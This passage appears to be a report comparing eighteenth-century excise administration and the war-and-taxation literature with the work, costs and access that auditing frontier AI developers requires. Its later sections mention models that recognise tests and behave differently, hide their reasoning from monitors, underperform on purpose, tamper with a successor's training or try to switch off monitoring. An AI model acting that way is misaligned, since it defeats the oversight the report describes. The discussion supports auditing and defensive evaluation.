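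However, large breweries were already becoming more common. Yeomans describes production moving from homes to commercial breweries from the fifteenth century, long before the excise, and thinks this made beer easier to tax. The excise may then have pushed the trade further in the same direction. In another review, Smith (2003) thinks taxation probably helped to reorganise brewing but wants a comparison with countries that taxed beer differently. He is less convinced that the excise reshaped the economy as a whole, because historians cannot say who ultimately bore the cost of even a single tax in this period.

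The customs service had a harder job than the excise because it had to police ships rather than fixed premises such as breweries. A captain could unload on a beach at night, and officers could do little against a large armed gang. Sweeting shows that the contrast historians have often drawn between an efficient excise and a corrupt customs is partly unfair. Much of the gap between what the customs collected and what reached the Treasury came from lawful refunds and export subsidies that Parliament had told the officers to pay.

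People also opposed the excise politically. Parliament complained in the 1691 Act that excise officers had meddled in parliamentary elections, and critics attacked the tax as a threat to liberty and property and a burden on the poor. There was a similar conflict in Prussia, where Frederick II reformed the urban excise in 1766 to get more money from the towns. *Taxpayer Opposition and Fiscal Reform in Prussia, c. 1766–1787* (Schui, 2011) finds that public pressure was largely responsible for the substantial changes Frederick's successor made in 1787.

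### Brewer's fiscal-military state

In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), Brewer described eighteenth-century Britain as a "fiscal-military state", one that organised its administration around raising taxes and loans to pay for war. Parliament approved the taxes, a professional service collected them, and investors lent at low interest because they trusted the revenue. Between half and three quarters of that revenue went on war. Brewer used the excise to overturn the common view among earlier historians that Britain had a small, weak government that left much of its work to amateur country gentlemen.

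The tax departments' full-time staff roughly tripled between 1690 and 1783. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, puts the number of revenue officers at 2,500 in 1690 and more than 8,000 in the eighteenth century. Those totals include customs officers, but the excise grew faster than any other branch of government. By 1725 it employed about a third of all government officials. The excise's share of government revenue rose from around 29 percent in the late 1690s to 52 percent in the early 1790s, according to figures Yeomans takes from the historian Martin Daunton.

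Some of that money came from taxing imports rather than from inspecting British producers. The excise also covered tea, foreign spirits and, later, tobacco from overseas, and officers collected much of this tax in the ports. *Dissecting the Sinews of Power* separates the revenue by product and calculates that goods traded overseas provided about 40 percent of customs and excise revenue early in the eighteenth century and more than half around 1800. Brewer accurately describes officers travelling from brewery to brewery, but he gives too little credit to the officers at the docks.

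The New York Review of Books called Brewer's term "fiscal-military state" a "meaningless tautology" because every state has raised taxes and fought wars. The criticism is somewhat fair to the term but applies less to Brewer's findings, since few states had a tax service as large and closely supervised as the excise, or could borrow as much against its revenue.

### Inspection that paid for itself

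The excise service deducted its running costs from the money it collected and passed the rest to the Exchequer, the government's treasury. The government could therefore compare what the service cost with what it raised. An account from 1731, now in the Hull University Archives, lists the number of excise staff, the yield of each duty, the gross and net totals, and the cost of managing the service.

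Suppose an excise officer costs 50 pounds a year, and his visits bring in 400 pounds that brewers would otherwise have kept. The government is 350 pounds better off, so it has a reason to keep hiring officers until the last one brings in no more than his pay. Some visits raise no extra money, since an honest brewer might have paid the same amount without one, and some only keep him honest. But the government can compare the service's total cost with its total receipts, and for the excise the receipts were far larger.

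Tilly expected taxes that were cheap to collect to leave small administrations behind, and he counted the excise among them. Yet the excise became one of the largest parts of the British government. This may be because hiring staff was profitable, so the excise could employ thousands of people and still cost little for each pound it raised. Neither Tilly nor Brewer puts it this way, and Britain clearly wanted the money mainly for war.

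A safety inspector's work does not bring in revenue the way a tax collector's does. If she finds a serious fault in an AI developer's safeguards and the company fixes it, she may have prevented a disaster that would have cost far more than her salary, but the treasury receives no money, and nobody can be sure the disaster would have happened. A fine might bring in something, but only if the company broke a rule.

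An excise commissioner could justify hiring another gauger by pointing to the extra duty he would collect. The head of a safety inspectorate has to persuade someone to pay for preventing accidents. If a safety inspector finds no fault, the developer may have been careful or the inspector may have missed something, and the inspectorate's accounts look the same in both cases.

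## Does later research support the claim that taxation for war built capacity?

The English excise fits Tilly's account, but evidence from one country is not enough to show that war usually had this effect. In the past two decades, economists and political scientists have compared tax records and wars across many countries. They mostly agree that war raised taxes in Europe between 1500 and 1800, though far more in some countries than in others. The wars of nineteenth-century Latin America left much weaker states behind.

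### Twelve states over three centuries

In *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, Karaman and Pamuk (2013) collected the central tax revenues of twelve European states from 1500 to 1800. To compare rich countries with poor ones, they divided revenue per person by an unskilled worker's daily wage. In the early sixteenth century, most governments took less than five days' wages per person each year. By the end of the eighteenth, the Dutch Republic took more than 20, and England, France, Spain, Austria and Prussia took between 10 and 20. Poland-Lithuania and the Ottoman Empire still took less than five.

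They measured the pressure of war by casualties per thousand inhabitants per year. They split each war's casualties equally between the two sides because they wanted to measure the pressure each government faced beforehand, and the real split would mostly show who lost. They then checked whether a state's taxes rose above its own average when it faced unusually heavy fighting, after removing changes common to all twelve states.

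One extra casualty per thousand people was associated with about two extra days' wages in tax. The average in the data was 0.15 casualties per thousand, which by the same estimate accounts for about a third of a day's wages, out of an average tax of about seven days' wages. Karaman and Pamuk consider their estimate a lower limit, because states copied one another's methods and the calculation removes any improvement that spread across Europe. Taxes also rose by 0.3 to 0.5 days' wages for each percentage-point increase in the share of people living in towns.

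Strong states might also start more wars, in which case taxation would lead to war rather than result from it. Karaman and Pamuk reply that disputed successions and diplomatic blunders determined when most wars broke out. They add that states won only slightly more than half of the wars they started, so rulers were poor judges of their own strength. This is a reasonable argument about when wars began, but tax revenue could still have affected how long rulers chose to keep fighting.

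Representative assemblies made no clear difference on average, because the eff

 differed between urban and rural countries. In countries with many towns, war raised taxes more where there was an assembly, but in rural countries it raised them more where there was none. Karaman and Pamuk attribute this to the elites' interests. Landowners relied on their own armed power to control land and labour, so they used an assembly to resist the king. Merchants had less to fear from a strong central government and could gain from its wars over trade and colonies. Poland-Lithuania, which had few towns and a powerful assembly of nobles, seems to fit the rural pattern.

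### When money began to win wars

Europeans fought constantly in the Middle Ages without building large tax administrations. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) try to explain why this changed after 1500. They also cite Bali and Warring States China as places where frequent war failed to produce strong states. The Chinese example is poor, because that period ended with the victory of Qin, one of the most centralised states of the ancient world.

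In their model, two rulers decide how much to spend on taking control of taxation from local nobles, knowing that the winner of a war will take revenue from the loser. If money has little effect on who wins, the threat of war discourages a king from building a good tax service, because a poorer neighbour has a fair chance of seizing the revenue. If money decides wars, the investment is worthwhile. But a ruler whose nobles and provinces resist him must spend more for the same result, and he may sensibly give up. The threat of war then strengthens united countries and weakens divided ones.

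Gennaioli and Voth think money became decisive in war because of new fortresses that could withstand cannon and standing armies that needed training all year. To check, they recorded who won 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650, it won more often, and its chances rose with the size of its advantage.

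The statistical support for a change around 1650 is weak. The article calls the later effect "highly significant", but it is significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest of the three usual thresholds. The estimate for the earlier period is based on 38 battles, and the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the standard error of either. The argument may well be right anyway, because military historians have other reasons to believe that war became more expensive.

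Gennaioli and Voth ranked states by how divided they were, based on how many separate states had occupied their territory in 1300, their size and their ethnic or linguistic mix. After 1650, tax revenue relative to wages fell from one half-century to the next in a third of the cases involving divided states, compared with one in eight for united ones. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and about 5 percent of it in 1780. The samples are small, and Gennaioli and Voth say they are looking for correlations that fit their theory, not proof of cause.

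### Uniform taxes and parliaments

A king who wanted more money could fail to get it because towns and provinces had their own tax privileges, and each hoped the others would pay. *Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913* (Dincecco 2009) dates two reforms in eleven countries. It dates fiscal centralisation from when a national government first collected taxes at uniform rates throughout the country, and limited government from when parliament gained lasting control of the budget. By the first definition, England centralised in 1066, France in 1790, Prussia in 1806 and Spain only in 1844.

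Dincecco compared each type of government with absolute monarchies that had not centralised. Centralised absolute monarchies collected about 25 to 28 percent more revenue per person, and centralised states with limited government collected about 86 to 92 percent more. Reading the logarithms directly as percentages gives lower approximations of 22 to 25 percent and 62 to 65 percent.

War seems to matter much less in his results. A country that faced the most populous enemy coalition in the data, instead of the least populous, raised about 7 percent more revenue. Civil wars, coups and revolutions reduced revenue by a similar amount. But several of the reforms resulted from war. French armies imposed uniform taxes on Belgium and the Netherlands, and Prussia reformed after France defeated it in 1806. Attributing the extra revenue to the reforms alone therefore leaves out war's role in causing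 them.

Dincecco also tested each country's revenue for sudden changes without specifying the reform dates in advance. The test found a rise of 60 percent in England around 1685, 145 percent in Prussia in 1806 and 40 percent in France around 1869. Each date is close to both a political reform and a major war. The test did not find a significant rise in France after the centralisation of 1790. It therefore confirms that revenue jumped at a few moments, as Tilly would expect, but it cannot separate the effects of political reform from those of war.

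### Why a government would invest in advance

A tax administration costs money years before it brings any in. Besley and Persson, in *The Origins of State Capacity*, built a model of when a government would pay that cost. They treat fiscal capacity as the highest tax rate the government can enforce, since people will hide their income from a higher one.

The model has two periods and two groups of citizens, one of which holds power. In the first period, the government can pay to raise the limit on taxes. In the second, everybody learns whether the country faces a common need, such as defence against an invasion, and which group now governs.

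The rulers value a pound for their own group at *h*, which is more than 1, and a pound for the other group at *l*, which is less than 1. If a pound of defence is worth at least *h*, they tax both groups as much as they can and spend the money on defence. If it is worth less, they tax the other group as much as they can and give the money to their own. An extra pound of future revenue is therefore worth this much to the present rulers:

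*V* = (1 − *q*)*A* + *q*(*p* − *w*)(*h* − *l*)

*q* is the chance that no pressing common need will arise, and *A* is the average value of a pound of defence if one does. *p* is the chance that the present rulers will still be in power, and *w* is their group's share of the country's productive wealth. The government invests until raising the tax limit further would cost at least *V* times national income.

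Suppose *h* is 1.5, *l* is 0.5, *A* is 3, and the chance of war (*w*) and the rulers' chance of staying in power (*p*) are both one half. Then *V* is 1.5. If the chance of war falls to one in ten, *V* drops to 0.3, and the government invests much less. If the rulers also have only a one in five chance of staying in power, *V* is 0.03, and they invest almost nothing, because their opponents would probably use the new tax service against them.

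In Besley and Persson's model, a government invests in tax collection today because it expects to need money for a common purpose in the future. A war that has already started discourages this investment, because money spent on tax collectors can't be spent on soldiers. But Tilly's kings built their tax offices during their wars. The difference comes partly from borrowing, which the model leaves out. A king with credit could pay for this year's army and next year's tax collectors at the same time.

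Their historical examples fit either account. Britain introduced an income tax in its 1798 budget, during its wars with France, and the United States did so in 1861, during the Civil War. Sweden introduced one in 1861 and expanded it in 1903, both times to pay for its armed forces. According to Gennaioli and Voth's summary, Besley and Persson also compared modern countries and found that those with more wars in their past collect more tax today. They call these results preliminary. The model does not require war, since a national health programme that both groups want would give a government the same reason to invest.

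### Wars that left little behind

Latin American countries fought several wars in the nineteenth century, but most came out with weak tax systems. The sociologist Miguel Angel Centeno, in *Blood and Debt* (2002), argued that their governments paid for these wars with customs duties, foreign loans and printed money. Their elites were too divided to support a strong central government, and the states had little administration to begin with. In his view, war strengthens a state only if it already has some capacity. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists existing state capacity among the conditions that scholars have proposed for war to build states. This condition is awkward for Tilly because he set out to explain where that capacity came from.

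The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst gave a different explanation for Africa in *States and Power in Africa* (2000). Land was plentiful and people were few, so precolonial rulers gained little from holding distant territory and found it expensive to control. After independence, other governments accepted the colonial borders, so a government that could not tax its countryside ran little risk of losing it to a neighbour, the threat that had pushed European kings to build tax services. Dincecco and Wang add that colonial borders cut across existing groups, which made it harder for people to agree on what a national government should provide.

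The Ottoman Empire fought many wars, but its central revenues lagged behind those of other European states in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, attribute this to the large share of tax revenue that intermediaries kept. The government later responded to military defeats by raising much more central revenue. War did help to build the Ottoman tax system, but only after a long delay.

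Foreign loans are the clearest explanation for why the link between war and taxation weakened after 1800. Queralt (2019), in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, compared wars around the world from 1816 onwards by how governments paid for them. A government that taxes its people for a war has to learn what they own and check that they pay. It may also have to share power with them, which gives later governments a reason to keep the tax system going. Borrowing abroad lets a government postpone all of this.

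Britain also borrowed enormous sums for its wars, but it taxed its own people to pay the interest, so borrowing alone does not explain the difference. In Queralt's account, foreign loans fail to build capacity when the borrower stops paying and its creditors then forgive the debt or accept a source of income other than taxes. The growth of international lending in the nineteenth century made this possible for many more governments.

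Domestic politics can have a similar effect. *Paying for War and Building States* distinguishes between governments supported by lenders and those supported by debtors. Lenders want a sound tax system because it pays their interest and keeps inflation down. Debtors gain from inflation because it reduces the real value of their debts, so a government that depends on them has less reason to reform taxes after a war.

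### Other explanations for the European state

Tilly's critics also doubt his account of Europe itself. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), the political scientist Scott Abramson collected data on European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that small ones remained common long after large armies and cannon should have eliminated them. He attributes this to economic growth, which allowed towns to remain independent where they were rich and numerous. Large states formed more easily where towns were few.

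Cederman and colleagues defended Tilly in *War Did Make States* (2023). They matched maps of European borders between 1490 and 1790 with records of wars and found that fighting played a major part in the expansion of states. Both findings can be true, because a few kingdoms can grow by conquest while dozens of small states survive elsewhere. Tilly's 1990 book also allowed for rich trading cities that bought their protection, so the survival of small states counts mainly against the simple version of his theory. Both studies offer little evidence on whether the winners acquired better tax offices.

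Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), gave trade the leading role in state formation. He argued that the growth of trade in the Middle Ages produced three kinds of political organisation: kingdoms such as France, city-states in Italy, and leagues of towns such as the Hansa in northern Europe. Kingdoms won, he argued, because a single ruler could standardise coins, weights and courts, and could make agreements that foreigners trusted. A league could do neither reliably, since its members could ignore its decisions. Money still mattered in his account, and in a later survey, *War, Trade, and State Formation*, he wrote that governments' ability to mobilise people for war and economic growth went "hand in hand" with their ability to raise revenue.

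The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse, in *Sacred Foundations* (2023), objects that Tilly's account starts too late. The medieval Church had courts, written records, trained clerks and taxes long before the expensive wars of the sixteenth century, and kings copied these institutions. Popes also worked to keep the Holy Roman Empire divided, which helps explain why so many small states survived in Germany and Italy. If she is right, rulers largely borrowed their institutions from the clergy instead of creating them to fight wars, but this doesn't undermine Tilly's claim that war made them grow.

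Benno Teschke argued in *The Myth of 1648* (2003) that war's effects depended on how the ruling class made its living. French nobles lived partly from offices and privileges, so French kings paid for war by selling more of them, which made the state harder to reform. English landlords lived increasingly from commercial farming and could accept a national tax system run by parliament. Tilly also described the sale of offices under Louis XIV, but he saw it as a detour on the way to direct rule, whereas Teschke thought war alone would never have ended it. Karaman and Pamuk's results partly support Teschke, since the same pressure of war produced different amounts of tax in urban and rural economies.

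### Does taxation make governments answer to people?

Tilly also thought that taxpayers had won rights and parliaments in return for their money. This claim is separate from the one about capacity, because a state can collect a great deal of tax without answering to the people who pay it, as Prussia did. Karaman and Pamuk found that in rural countries, governments without assemblies were better at turning war into revenue.

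The Netherlands shows how the bargain could work. After 1815, King Willem I had a uniform tax system and a constitution that gave parliament little control over his budgets, which it considered only once every ten years. According to Dincecco, Willem spent heavily, hid the state of his finances and ran up a debt of more than 200 percent of national output. When this was discovered in 1839, parliament vetoed the next budget and he gave up the throne. From 1848 the government had to submit a budget every year. Parliament had power over the king because he could not carry on without its consent, but it still took almost 25 years to bring him under control.

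Michael Ross's *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004) tested whether taxation makes countries more democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Higher taxes alone did not have this effect, but countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to government services. Taxpayers seem to object more to getting too little for their taxes than to high taxes themselves, which also means that a government can keep them quiet by spending more on them.

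Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries that tax more also differ in many other ways. Jonathan Weigel avoided this problem in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) by studying a tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The provincial government sent property tax collectors door to door in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. For most residents, it was the first time the state had registered them or asked them to pay a formal tax.

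In neighbourhoods with the campaign, 11.6 percent of owners paid the property tax, compared with 0.1 percent in those without it. People there were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or hand in an assessment of the government, an increase of roughly 31 percent. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income. The collectors visited neighbourhoods chosen at random, so the campaign almost certainly caused these differences.

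The experiment is good evidence for the first half of Tilly's bargain, that people demand more from their government when it taxes them. It did not test whether the government then made any concessions. European rulers made theirs over decades, usually when they badly needed money and could not get it by force, and no short experiment can reproduce that.

### Which claims hold, and under what conditions

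The best-supported claim is that war pushed up taxes in early modern Europe. Karaman and Pamuk find this even when they compare each state only with itself over time, though the effect they measure is modest. Goenaga et al. note that the total wars of the twentieth century also expanded state revenues dramatically, but that few cross-national studies cover the period in between.

War built lasting capacity only under certain conditions. The government had to pay for the war largely from taxes, or repay its loans from them. It also needed a taxable economy and elites who would cooperate or could not stop it. In commercial countries such as England and the Dutch Republic, an assembly that lenders and taxpayers trusted helped build capacity, but in Poland a strong assembly helped the nobles block reform. The claim about accountability is also conditional, because people who pay can bargain only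 with a government that needs their consent.

Scholars still dispute whether war created the large territorial state or mainly enlarged institutions that came from the Church, trade or changes in landholding. They also dispute what the revenue figures measure. Ogilvie (2023) argues in *State Capacity and Economic Growth* that revenue is a flawed measure of state capacity and that historians should look at what states spent their money on. By Gennaioli and Voth's estimate, armies and navies regularly took 80 percent or more of government spending in this period. A rise in revenue therefore shows that a state had become better at collecting taxes and could afford more soldiers, but tax figures alone cannot show whether its courts and other offices also improved.

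## What does auditing a frontier AI developer require, and who does it now?

Auditing a frontier AI developer requires reading the company's documents, testing its models, attacking their safeguards, checking its security, examining models that only its own staff can use, and interviewing the people who made the decisions. This work is too varied for one person with a manual, whereas an English excise officer could learn much of his trade from one manual and measure a brewer's vats alone. An auditor can read published documents without asking anyone, but almost everything else depends on access that the developer controls.

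### Reading the developer's case

Frontier developers publish long reports explaining why they think their models are safe enough to use. Checking a report takes people who know the technology and can spot a weak argument or bad statistics. They need very little computing power, but they can check the report much better if they can see the private material behind it.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had a small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including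 METR's own tests, supported it, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR checked the same section of Anthropic's next report, this time with a private version and a lot of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

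Some of the choices that matter most in these documents look like technical details. When GPT-6 Astra refuses a request in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 50. It scores 80 under OpenAI's rule, but 30 if refusals count as failures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, considers OpenAI's rule defensible but objects that nothing in the published document marks it as a judgement call. An auditor has to find out which rule each company used before comparing their scores.

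### Testing models and their safeguards

An auditor can rerun the developer's own model evaluations or design new ones. Rerunning them shows whether the developer reported its results accurately. New tests may find something the developer never looked for, but they take longer and need specialists such as virologists or security researchers as well as engineers.

What testers can learn depends as much on which version of the model they get as on the questions they ask. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. Groups that tested for biological and cyber dangers received the model both with and without safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to answer. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through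 a problem, and look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

Some experiments need more computing power than outsiders usually have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of repeating the experiment, because few organisations outside the major developers had the equipment and expertise to repeat it. The assessors' comments led OpenAI to change the retraining process. But because they only reviewed OpenAI's work, they would probably have missed any mistake that left no trace in the records.

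Testing safeguards means trying to make a model break its own rules, which takes more ingenuity as the safeguards improve. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, once needed only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for the next generation of models.

### Looking inside the company

A security check needs access to the developer's networks, permissions and logs, and people who know how to break into computer systems. It needs little computing power. The auditor's systems need protection too, since an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of its credit. In May METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying, without success, to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes neither incident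 exposed anything sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

Developers often use new models internally long before they sell them. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise at this stage, for example if a model tampers with the training of its successor. Apollo also thinks testing a finished model could not have caught the fault behind the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because it arose much earlier in development. To look for such problems, an auditor needs access to the unreleased models, records of what they have done inside the company, and enough computing power to run them.

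Developers can agree to give this kind of access, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Interviews need no computing, only someone who knows what to ask and employees who feel free to answer. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews are valuable because employees "tell you what you're missing".

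METR combined several of these tasks in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

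They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the test scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Two competent gaugers should agree on the volume of a vat of beer, but the speed of AI progress depends partly on which tests the auditor counts, so even an auditor with excellent access may get a wide range of estimates.

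### What a small team would cost

METR's study took about 27 weeks of one person's time, or a little over six months. Apollo Research is carrying out a larger assessment at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, or two years of one person's time if all six work on nothing else.

Suppose a government audits one developer for a year. It carries out one investigation the size of Apollo's and four the size of METR's, and employs a security specialist and a lead auditor throughout. This takes about 73 months of work, or six full-time staff. The workload is based on those two projects, but every price in the table is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

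| Yearly cost | Assumption | At government pay | At developers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six staff | $250,000 or $1 million each, including overheads | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Computing for evaluations | The same in both cases | $1 million | $1 million |
| Tools, security and secure offices | The same in both cases | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $3 million | $7.5 million |

Under these assumptions, matching developers' pay makes the audit two and a half times as expensive. The computing figure is the least certain. An auditor who wanted to repeat experiments like the retraining of gpt-oss might need ten times as much computing, which would raise the totals to $12 million and $16.5 million and make salaries matter much less.

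Even the higher totals are small by the industry's standards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than fifty times the $7.5 million budget. That money will pay for much more than one audit, but the comparison suggests that a rich country could afford a small team.

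Hiring the team may be harder. With the four-to-one pay gap assumed here, a salary budget of $1.5 million pays for six people at government rates, or one and a half at developers' rates. Developers also pay partly in shares, which evaluators cannot accept without losing their independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This removes what may be the most valuable part of a developer's offer, so a public body has to attract people with something else, such as the chance to see inside several companies.

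A developer can also try to buy a whole organisation, and may be willing to pay more than any government is likely to match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, and is now one of its outside assessors.

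### Why the work is getting harder

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from developers, governments, universities and other organisations. It describes four places where an overseer can look for trouble: a model's internal computations, its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. Existing methods largely work on today's models, but the researchers identified more than twenty ways those methods could stop working, and they do not think the newer methods are ready to replace them.

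One of these problems has already begun, as frontier models are getting better at recognising a test and changing their behaviour during it. Excise officers had to deal with brewers who cheated, but the beer itself could not change its properties in response to being measured.

In December 2026 the Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. They increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what they do write when asked to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on its good behaviour as the safeguard.

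Anyone with patience and some training can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. An auditor who can no longer rely on that reasoning has to study the model's internal computations, which takes much deeper access and researchers who specialise in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers. These researchers cost more to hire, and developers want to hire them too.

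The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether future models will reason entirely in internal states that humans cannot read. They also disagreed about "honeypots", staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. If a model recognises the staging, its good behaviour may be poor evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on a test of its model's behaviour, but training may have taught the model only to pass that test.

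Her objection is strong for loss of control, the question she is discussing, but it applies less to other parts of an audit. An auditor needs no new science to find out whether a company kept its promises about testing, or how many employees can copy the weights. A government could start with those questions while researchers work on the others.

### How much AI tools can help

AI may let a small staff do the work of a much larger one. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models during the study of its research, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. A new auditor can also use existing software, since AISI made parts of its evaluation tools public in June 2026.

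AI tools can probably save auditors the most time in reading. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 records of a model's behaviour to check, at five minutes each. Working forty hours a week, she would need almost 21 weeks. If an AI tool picks out the 200 most suspicious records, she can read those in about 17 hours.

She also needs to know what the tool missed. She could read a random 300 of the remaining 9,800 records, which would take another 25 hours. If she finds nothing wrong, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) gives her 95 percent confidence that the tool missed problems in no more than about 1 percent of the 9,800, or 98 records. That is good enough for a common fault. But if a model tried to switch off its monitoring only twice in 10,000 runs, and the tool flagged neither attempt, she would very probably miss both.

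An auditor who uses AI to search a developer's records must also choose whose model to use, and the best models come from the companies under audit. If she uses the developer's own model, she is relying on it not to overlook faults in itself or in related models. She could use a competitor's model, but the developer may object to sending it confidential data.

Developers use the same AI tools to run more experiments, so auditors will also have more material to check. AI could plausibly let six auditors do the analysis of thirty, but it cannot make a company grant them access to the evidence or persuade a nervous employee to talk.

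### Who does the work now

Developers still do most of the checking themselves. They design the tests, run them and write up the results. Until recently, they invited outsiders mainly to examine a model shortly before its release.

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

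Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR such access. It is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

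*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, sets out the terms Anthropic announced. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may publicly criticise a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

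Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's study of its research, which began in August. It could remove anything that was not already public. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic gave a serious reason, which was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps, but readers have to take part of its reasoning on trust.

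OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI decides what access each assessor gets based on the work the assessor has agreed to do. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, this access can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

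Apollo's team is looking for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the run that OpenAI has agreed to open.

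Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for faults such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve every member of the team. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

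Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since the main purpose is to help OpenAI fix its models.

The new terms are still better than the ones OpenAI described in November 2025, when it reviewed and approved assessors' publications and its sample contract treated the assessor's own work as OpenAI's confidential information. It offered to pay every assessor, whatever the results, though some declined payment. Some of the older caution remains, as OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the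 company has already broken a promise.

### Whether private assessors can be independent

Private assessors already exist, which gives them a great advantage over a new public inspectorate. They have capable staff and experience from examining several developers, and they need no legislation to begin. METR's record also suggests that an evaluator can still criticise a developer that gives it access. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's statistics, suggested that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold, and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed.

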